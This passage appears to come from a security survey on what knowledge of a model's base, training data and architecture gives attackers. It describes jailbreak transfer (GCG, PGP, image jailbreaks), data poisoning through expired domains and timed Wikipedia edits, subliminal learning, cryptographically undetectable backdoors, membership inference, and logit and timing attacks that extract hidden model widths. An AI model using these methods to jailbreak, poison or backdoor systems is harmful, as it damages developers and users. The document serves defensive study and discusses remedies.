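| String prepared on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| String prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Best of four strings for each request | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

These models are long out of date, so the rates don't apply to current ones, but the pattern is still informative. Adding Guanaco as a surrogate made the attack much more successful against Claude 1 and slightly less successful against GPT-4, while almost nothing worked against Claude 2. Zou and colleagues also found that transfer improved during the first half of the search, then declined as the string overfitted to the surrogates, which is roughly what one would expect from Demontis and colleagues' account of complex surrogates.

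Later researchers found such transfer unreliable, especially against models with heavy safety training. Angell and colleagues looked for what predicts it. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers to each. They measured how similar two models were by checking how often both placed the same prompts, from a set of 10,000 harmless ones, close together in their internal representations. Whenever two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other well. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. However, they measured transfer by how well one model's results predict another's, so a pair can score highly even if few jailbreaks work on either model.

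### Image jailbreaks and shared components

Many vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, combine an existing image encoder with an existing language model, so different models can share either part. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pictures prepared on one such model also jailbreak others. Across more than 40 open models, the pictures always jailbroke the surrogate model they were prepared on, and almost never any other. Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no difference, and neither did preparing the picture on eight models at once.

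Pictures prepared on one model transferred only partially, and only to near-copies of it. When four models started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data, a picture prepared on one raised the others' harmfulness score, as judged by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the model it was prepared on was 87.5%. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% for an ordinary picture. A picture prepared on eight near-copies of the target transferred strongly in most cases, but few attackers will have that many.

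*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation for why attacks on a model's input can transfer to a similar model when attacks on its internal numbers don't. Two networks can give identical outputs even if the second stores its internal numbers in rotated coordinates. Any change to the input then affects both equally, but a change made directly to the first network's internal numbers points in a different direction in the second, and its effect there depends on the angle between the two directions. The paper proves that under a random rotation, the chance of exactly equal harm is zero. This test is too strict, because even an attack that kept 99% of its effect would fail it. A better argument is that with thousands of internal dimensions, a random rotation leaves the two directions nearly perpendicular, so little of the attack's effect carries over.

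The attacker's model and the target model can take the same image as input, but each vision-language model learns its own way of converting pixels into internal numbers, using an encoder and a connector, before they reach the language model. An image jailbreak may therefore behave more like a change to those internal numbers than like a change of wording. This would explain why such jailbreaks transfer between near-copies of a model, whose internal representations have had little time to diverge.

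The failures may also have come from the attack method. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes them to the usual loss function, whose jagged surface leads to pictures that fit only the surrogate. Its attack, UltraBreak, limits the pictures it searches and uses a smoother loss, and the paper reports that the results transfer between models. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming such attacks were impossible. Their result is good evidence that the methods of 2024 transferred badly, but it gives little reason to rely on poor transfer as a defence now.

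### Weaknesses inherited from an open base model

A fine-tuned model starts from its base's weights, so the two are usually much more alike than models that different developers trained separately. To test how far jailbreaks carry over, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, fine-tuned eight safety-trained open chat models, each on five ordinary datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. The attacker could study the base model but could not query the fine-tuned ones. A jailbreak counted only if it worked on both the surrogate and the target. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the bases, averaged over their fine-tuned versions.

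| Attack and where it was prepared | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, on the fine-tuned target itself | 47.4 | 34.8 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
| GCG, on the target's base | 24.4 | 12.4 | 30.0 | 24.4 |
| GCG, on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna together | 40.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| PGP, on the target's base | 69.6 | 75.8 | 86.2 | 67.2 |

With GCG, an attacker who had the base model instead of the target model kept about a third to a half of his success. Without the right base model, he usually did much worse. The pair of surrogates in the third row did well only against models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, which was one of the pair.

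Tan and colleagues designed Probe-Guided Projection (PGP) to find jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the base model on whatever data he has and records which jailbreaks still work on them. He then trains a simple classifier to predict from the base model's internal state whether a jailbreak will survive. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier's accuracy was about 75% or higher in the later layers. Finally, he searches for prompts that push the internal state in the directions associated with survival. His copies do not need to be fine-tuned for the target's task. Against a model fine-tuned for code, the attack worked about as well whether or not any of the copies had been trained on code. Each fine-tuning run took about 45 minutes on eight high-end processors.

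PGP prepared on the base model beat GCG prepared on the target because PGP is a better search method, but access to the target's weights can still help. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts by mutation, succeeded 100% of the time when prepared on fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek 7B, compared with 89% for PGP prepared on the base model.

Further training on human preferences lowered PGP's success rate to between 54% and 76%, depending on the base model. On two models with 70 billion parameters, PGP succeeded 52% to 64% of the time, but these models had been only lightly fine-tuned, with their base weights frozen. These results don't show how well a large model's weaknesses survive long and thorough retraining.

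Whether an attack picture prepared on an open model also works on a fine-tuned version depends on which parts the developer retrains. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prepared pictures on the open model Qwen2-VL and tried them on versions fine-tuned with safety data. Ordinary PGD pictures worked 41% to 71% of the time when fine-tuning of the 7B model left the image encoder unchanged, but never when it changed the encoder. Wang and colleagues then added random noise to the open model's encoder at every step, so that the picture had to work on many slightly different encoders, and added a text instruction about how the answer should begin. With both additions, the attack succeeded on 86.5% of requests to the fully fine-tuned 7B model and 96.4% to the 2B one. Without the noise, the rate for the 7B model was 1.9%.

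These figures probably overstate the harm, since Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it began with the requested phrase and contained no standard words of refusal. In a separate test without the text instruction, the picture alone raised the share of toxic continuations from 15% to 58%. The picture transferred poorly to GPT-4o, and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family.

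Fine-tuning can introduce weaknesses that the base model lacks. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) found in *Accidental Vulnerability* that features of the fine-tuning data can cause them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Qwen2-VL 7B on general data raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse, without any attack, from 0.4% to 45%. Tan and colleagues' experiments give firmer evidence that weaknesses are inherited from the base model, because their fine-tuned models still refused almost every harmful request made without a jailbreak.

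### What naming the base model gives away

A designer who names the base model tells attackers which surrogate to download. With GCG, knowing the base model could determine whether the attack was worth trying. This knowledge mattered less with PGP, because prompts prepared on the wrong base still succeeded more than 60% of the time for many pairs of models, although the right base usually worked best.

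An attacker can still guess the base model if its name is kept secret. If he has narrowed it down to ten models, he can prepare a prompt on each and send all ten. He then has to do ten times the preparation and may make up to nine failed attempts, which a monitor might notice. Outsiders can also sometimes identify the model from its answers.

Tan and colleagues suggest a way to weaken the link even when the base is public. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly reorders the units inside each layer and rescales parts of the attention mechanism, without changing the model's outputs. On four bases, this cut PGP's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. The benefit presumably comes from the rescaling, which changes how strongly training affects each weight. Reordering alone should leave the model with the same weaknesses, because standard training treats a unit the same wherever it sits in its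 layer. Attackers who tried ten random rescalings of their own reached about 30% at best, but a more carefully designed attack might do better.

If the retailer announces its base model, an attacker can fine-tune a few copies on public customer-service conversations and send the assistant only the prompts that work on every copy. Those prompts would still have to get past the input and output classifiers, a kind of safeguard that was not among the existing defences Tan and colleagues tried. If the assistant also accepts photographs and the retailer left the image encoder unchanged, pictures prepared on the public model might work on the assistant without any special method.

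## What knowledge of the training setup makes possible

An attacker who wants to influence a developer's next model before it exists needs facts such as where the developer collects training data and on what day. These facts can't be learned from the weights of a finished model, but some are public even when the weights are secret. Other facts about training help an attacker hide a behaviour in a model or find out whose records went into it.

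### Where the data come from, and when

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change part of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to make such changes, both of which rely on information that anyone can look up.

The first attack exploits how large image collections are published. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. Website owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy those names and serve different pictures to all later downloaders. The attacker can't change the captions, but he can read them in the list and buy the domains whose captions suit his purpose.

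In 2023, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Another collection, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it came out. Its makers had spent nearly a year gathering it, and by then 0.1% of the images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. An attack can succeed with a much smaller share of the images. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and in 60% of their attempts the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they had intended. They also bought a few of the expired domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

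The second way depends on timing. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. Developers, however, train on official snapshots. English Wikipedia makes one on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace, and publishes the time at which copying starts. If $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot and $t_i$ the moment it reaches article $i$, then

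$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. If the last snapshot reached an article nine hours after it began, the next one will too, give or take about half an hour. The attacker makes his edit shortly before that, and the snapshot keeps it even if a volunteer removes it from the live page soon afterwards.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for the bans and rate limits that such an attacker would soon face. Many smaller Wikipedias were easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. The highest estimate for any language was 25.3%.

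After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the image collections began to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular downloading program added an option to reject pictures that don't match their hashes. However, in one older collection, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online matched the originals, so a strict check would discard 1.8 million pictures, most of them presumably harmless. Three collections published after the warning have no hashes.

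Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them from a badly timed edit. The random order would work much like Kerckhoffs's key, since the procedure could stay public while Wikipedia drew a new order each time. They also suggested holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which has no moderators and no trusted original to compare with.

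### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. If that share is what matters, an attacker has to know roughly how large the training set is to know how much to plant, and developers don't always disclose its size.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then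 random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same average length (1,680 tokens) an attacker would need if he had to supply 0.1% of the text.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
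| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, while 100 were too few. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and with 250 documents the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

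The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other backdoors. One backdoor made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Its success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Another made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones were needed.

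An attacker who plants a backdoor of this kind therefore doesn't need to know how large the training set is. He still has to get his documents into it and past any filters, so it helps to know where and when the developer collects data.

It is less clear whether such backdoors last. Language models go through several further stages of training before release, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues as evidence that backdoors survive those later stages, but Souly and colleagues had explicitly left that question open. Poison that shifts a model's opinions may fade faster in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack through public online discussions that become part of a model's training data. When the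 poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a 65-million-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 18.6 percentage points more often, which fell to 7.4 points after instruction tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect after the same tuning. All of these models are very small by current standards.

The near-constant number may also be specific to backdoors. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured the harm poison does to a model's performance on ordinary text, and found that the damage depended on the model's size and how far training had progressed.

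### What a poisoner loses by knowing less

In the experiments described so far, the attacker had all the knowledge he needed. Suciu and colleagues tested their poisoning attack, StingRay, with some of that knowledge withheld. To make a detector miss one particular malicious app, StingRay adds a few of that app's features to harmless apps. The altered apps are still harmless, so whoever labels the training data will usually label them harmless, and the detector learns to treat those features as signs that an app is harmless. The attacker tests the altered apps on a surrogate model, which he trains using whatever he knows.

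With full knowledge, the attack succeeded for half of its targets on Drebin, the Android malware detector, and for 70% on an image classifier. Hiding features from the attacker protected Drebin the most. An attacker who knew 20% or 60% of the features succeeded at most 12% of the time. On the image classifier, Suciu and colleagues hid features by cropping the attacker's copies of the pictures. The attacker then overestimated his success, expecting more than 84% of his attacks to work, but even with about two-thirds of each picture hidden, he did about as well as an attacker with full knowledge.

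Hiding the design of the image classifier gave little protection. An attacker whose surrogate had fewer or narrower layers did nearly as well as one who knew the real design. Knowing more of the training data made the attack on Drebin more successful, but it didn't always help against the image classifier. An attacker with more pictures of his own did worse than one with fewer. Suciu and colleagues think this is because he was more likely to build his poison on pictures that weren't in the target's training data, and the poison works best when the originals are there too.

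They also tried an existing evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. It succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge, but only 19% of the time when he trained his surrogate on a large set of images that only partly overlapped with the target's. Demontis and colleagues, however, found that their attacks on digits transferred well even between models trained on entirely different images. The two studies used different attacks and networks, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither shows how well attacks transfer in general.

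These findings apply only partly to the retailer. Its assistant reads the customer's text directly and has no separate list of features to hide. A rule for suspending accounts is more like Drebin, because it might combine the messages with an account's age or payment history, and an attacker may not know which of these it uses.

### The model from which training starts

An attacker who knows the base model can prepare jailbreaks on it, as the last section showed, and may also be able to use it to produce training data that pass on a hidden trait. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one version, the experimenters tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any visible reference to cats and fine-tune a "student" model on the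 numbers. The student then becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. It didn't appear when the teacher and student started from independent random weights. Their explanation is that, under certain conditions, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher as it learns to imitate the teacher's outputs.

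A simplified case shows why. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta$, and a small change $\delta$ gives the teacher its love of cats. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One small training step to reduce the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by $\delta$:

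$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, so it isn't guaranteed to move in the same direction.

When the teacher's trait comes from a prompt, the teacher's weights don't change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites Blank and colleagues, who found that adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations has nearly the same effect as the prompt, and that the student learns a similar vector. It also cites evidence that backdoors can pass from teacher to student in this way.

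An attacker could use this to poison data that look clean. Suppose the retailer buys artificial customer conversations to add to its transcripts, and the supplier knows which base model the retailer uses. The supplier could generate the conversations with a biased copy of that model, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of them. This attack is still speculative, because the effect was strongest with number sequences and may be much weaker in ordinary conversation.

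Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student models must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because only networks that start out alike develop the same internal links between a bias and its traces in the data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the training text and its order, the size and the architecture, and found that teacher and student need not share any of them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) holds that the effect appears most consistently when both come from the same model. Knowing the base model therefore probably makes the attack more reliable, but keeping its name secret won't reliably prevent it.

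### A trainer with a secret key

The attackers described so far have been outsiders, but a company that trains a model for someone else knows everything about the training. It can use this knowledge to plant a backdoor that the client can't find by inspecting the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain kinds of model in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans, and the company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

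Their first method uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. It works as follows:

1. The company generates two linked keys. The signing key, which it keeps, produces signatures. The verification key can only check them.
2. It trains an honest classifier and adds a small component containing the verification key.
3. For every application, this component treats some of the digits as a message and others as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise it does nothing.
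4. To get a loan approved, the company signs the application with its secret key and writes the signature into the insignificant digits.

An ordinary application will practically never contain a valid signature by chance, so the classifier will look normal in the bank's tests. The bank could examine every weight and still not find an application that sets off the backdoor, because finding one would require forging a signature. Seeing some of the company's altered applications wouldn't help the bank make new ones either. All of this assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

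The bank might, however, notice that the network contains a component for checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues' second method leaves no such trace, but they proved it only for simple networks. One of these, a random Fourier feature network, has a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Only the output weights $w_i$ are learned. It classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

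$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi\left(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i\right)\right)$$

where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the random numbers for unit $i$, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies each entry of $g_i$ by the matching entry of $x$ and adds up the results. The company picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to the input then moves every cosine by some number of full turns and a half turn, which reverses its sign. If the bracket for one unit was 0.1, for example, its cosine was 0.81. If $s$ adds 3.5, the bracket becomes 3.6 and the cosine −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision does too.

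To notice the backdoor, the bank would have to distinguish the company's $g_i$ from honestly chosen random numbers without knowing $s$. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. The bank can't tell even if it has the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves. If it demanded proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, the company could provide it, because it cheated only in choosing the random numbers. This backdoor is easier to steal than the first, though, because anyone who sees an application before and after the company altered it can subtract one from the other to find $s$.

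*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof applies only to networks with one hidden layer and random weights from a known distribution. The proof therefore doesn't cover today's large networks, whose developers train every layer. A later construction by Kalavasis and colleagues covers any neural network, including language models, but it depends on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. The signature method works on any classifier. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implements it for image classification and reports that checking the signatures takes a lot of computation. These results suggest that inspecting a model can't in general prove it free of backdoors, but nobody has shown that a commercial language model contains one of this kind.

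A client can protect itself without detecting the backdoor. It can supply the random numbers for training, or generate them jointly with the trainer, and demand proof that the trainer used them. This takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't help a client who hired the trainer for its expertise and can't specify the program in advance. The client can also add random noise to each input and average the results, so that small changes to the input have little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that requires a larger change. Further training may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent no longer changes its weights.

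### Finding out which records a developer used

Knowledge of the training procedure also helps an outsider with membership inference, which aims to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. A model usually predicts a text better if it was trained on it, so its loss on that text is lower. The loss alone isn't enough to identify a training record, because it also depends on how predictable the text is. A nursery rhyme is easier for any model to predict than a list of serial numbers.

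The strongest attacks get around this with reference models, also called shadow models. The attacker trains many models with the target's architecture and training settings, each on a random half of a large collection of similar text, so about half of them are trained on any given record. He then compares the target's loss on the record with theirs. Suppose the losses average 2.0 for models trained on the record and 2.4 for the others, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in each group. If each group's losses follow a bell curve, a target loss of 2.1 is about 2.7 times as likely for a model trained on the record as for one that wasn't. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses this ratio to decide whether the target was trained on the record.

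This takes a lot of computation for language models, since every reference model needs its own training run. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to see how well LiRA could do. They report its success as AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random record from the training data higher than a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The table shows the results for models trained on each text once, with 128 reference models for each attack.

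| Parameters of the target | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Even an attacker with all this knowledge and computing power did only moderately better than chance, and larger models weren't consistently more or less vulnerable. More reference models would hardly have helped; in a separate test, going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data made a bigger difference. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

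Some papers report better results on language models from attacks that need far fewer resources, but many of them used a flawed test. They took texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, so an attack could score well just by recognising newer text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that "blind" methods, which never query the model, beat published attacks on such tests. Its benchmark avoids the problem by using models whose developers published both the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Texts used in training just before and just after a copy was saved come from the same source, but that copy was trained only on the earlier ones. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned texts into multiple-choice questions and reports an average AUC of 0.873 on six models, including GPT-4o. That is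 high for an attack without reference models, and the result should be treated with caution until someone repeats it on a benchmark like *CheckMIABench*.

Fine-tuned models are easier targets, and knowing the base model helps an attacker, who can compare the target with a nearly identical model that wasn't trained on the private data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that examines the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. If the fine-tuned model still gives the correct tokens more probability there than the base model does, it was probably trained on the text. On a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, the attack identified 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. An earlier attack identified 17.5% under the same conditions.

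GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the rates for the retailer's assistant could be quite different. The attacker would also need the text of the conversation he wanted to check and the probability the assistant gives to each token in it. The retailer's transcripts are therefore most exposed if the retailer names the assistant's base model and the assistant's interface returns those probabilities.

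## How outsiders learn a hidden design

The retailer can refuse to name its base model, but it has to answer its customers, and every answer depends on the model behind it. Outsiders have worked out parts of hidden designs from the numbers and words a service returns and from how long it takes to respond, and sometimes someone who already knows the design tells them about it.

### What the scores behind each word reveal

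At its last step, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of internal numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. The model then multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

Here $h$ is the internal list, $W$ the table and $z$ the logits. Widths are usually a few thousand, while a vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this mismatch to measure the unpublished widths of OpenAI models.

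A toy model of width 2 with a vocabulary of five tokens shows how. Its table is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Internal list (hidden) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0, 3) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5, −1) |
| Third | (4, 3) | (4, 3, 7, 5, 2) |

The attacker sees only the last column, but he can check that the third row is the sum of the first two. Every further row will also be a mixture of those two, because every output is a multiple of $W$'s first column plus a multiple of its second. The five logits therefore vary in only two independent ways rather than five. The number of independent rows, called the rank, can never exceed the width, and in practice it equals the width once the attacker has collected enough outputs.

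Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no output is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of the collected outputs, which measure how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looks for where these values drop to the level of rounding noise. Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047 on Pythia 1.4B, an open model of width 2,048.

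Commercial services don't return every logit. In early 2024, OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities ("logprobs") of the five likeliest tokens. It also let users set a logit bias, an amount added to the logits of chosen tokens, which developers use to encourage or ban particular words. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time by a large bias $B$, so that all four appeared in the top five beside the token $R$ that was normally the likeliest. For each raised token $i$, the returned logprobs $y$ then give

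$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

They repeated this with other tokens until they had rebuilt as much of each output as they needed. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the method on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths they found were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole table $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
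| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attack recovers $W$ only up to an unknown transformation of the internal numbers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. An attacker who wants the gradient needs all the layers, so $W$ alone is of little direct use to him. The width still helps him guess the model's overall size.

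Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. For gpt-3.5-turbo they saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, reasoning that widths are traditionally powers of two and that corrupted outputs would have inflated the count. That convention is weak evidence, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two. A width of 4,608, which is a multiple of 512 like 1,536, would fit the raw reading without assuming any corrupted outputs.

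### What still works on restricted services

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Withholding logprobs isn't enough to stop it, because an attacker who can still set a token's bias can raise it until the model picks that token. The bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they could see logprobs.

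Recent papers give conflicting accounts of what services return today. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) says OpenAI is the only major provider that still returns logprobs, and only for a handful of models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return the top 20 logprobs. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the logprob of the token the model chose, and have withdrawn logit bias.

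Ellis and colleagues showed that even one token's logprob per reply reveals something about the width. They wrote prompts from unusual mixtures of characters, including emoji, Braille and Hebrew, which leave a model very unsure what comes next, and sampled each prompt many times. They then estimated the rank from the tokens that had turned up under most of the prompts.

On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $100,000 at $0.25 per million tokens. The largest runs drew a million samples from each of some 20,000 prompts, or 20 billion replies. A provider would surely notice that many requests containing Braille and emoji. Ellis and colleagues did not try the attack on a commercial service.

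They estimated the number of layers from the time the model took to produce its first token after a very long prompt. Each layer compares every token with the others, so the time grows with the square of the prompt's length:

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ the length of the prompt and $d$ the width. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from timing open models of known design. If the width estimate is 25% too high, the depth estimate comes out 20% too low. Even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct width, estimates of depth and total size were off by about half on average for models with over 3 billion parameters. The Qwen3.5 family needed a different $\beta$ from the other models. An outsider also has to allow for the service's hardware, which they usually don't know.

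Other estimates of a model's size need only the text of its answers. A model can't work out obscure facts, such as a minor institution's founding year, from general knowledge, so it has to store them, and larger models can store more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) calibrates this relation on open models and uses it to estimate the capacity of 97 proprietary ones. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead tests how well models have memorised famous texts, and derives lower bounds on their size. Such estimates also depend on what the developer put in the training data, and they don't reveal how the parameters are arranged. However, a provider could hardly prevent them without making the model worse at answering questions.

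### Timing and shared caches

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as timing. Response times can reveal more than a model's depth. Many services cache the intermediate results of recent prompts to save work. If a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the service reuses those results and the first token arrives sooner.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, then sent others that began with the same letters, and checked whether the second group got faster responses than entirely new prompts. A test cost at most $8.44. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another customer's. On those seven services, an attacker could guess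 how someone else's prompt began and check the guess by timing the response.

The audit also revealed part of a hidden architecture. OpenAI had published nothing about the design of text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into lists of numbers for use in search. Most such models are either decoders or encoders. In a decoder, each token depends only on earlier tokens, so stored results for the start of a text stay valid whatever follows. In an encoder, each token also depends on later ones, so a new ending makes the stored results useless. OpenAI's model answered faster when only the last 5% of a prompt had changed, yet it still returned a different list of numbers. If it is a transformer, as nearly all such models are, it must be a decoder.

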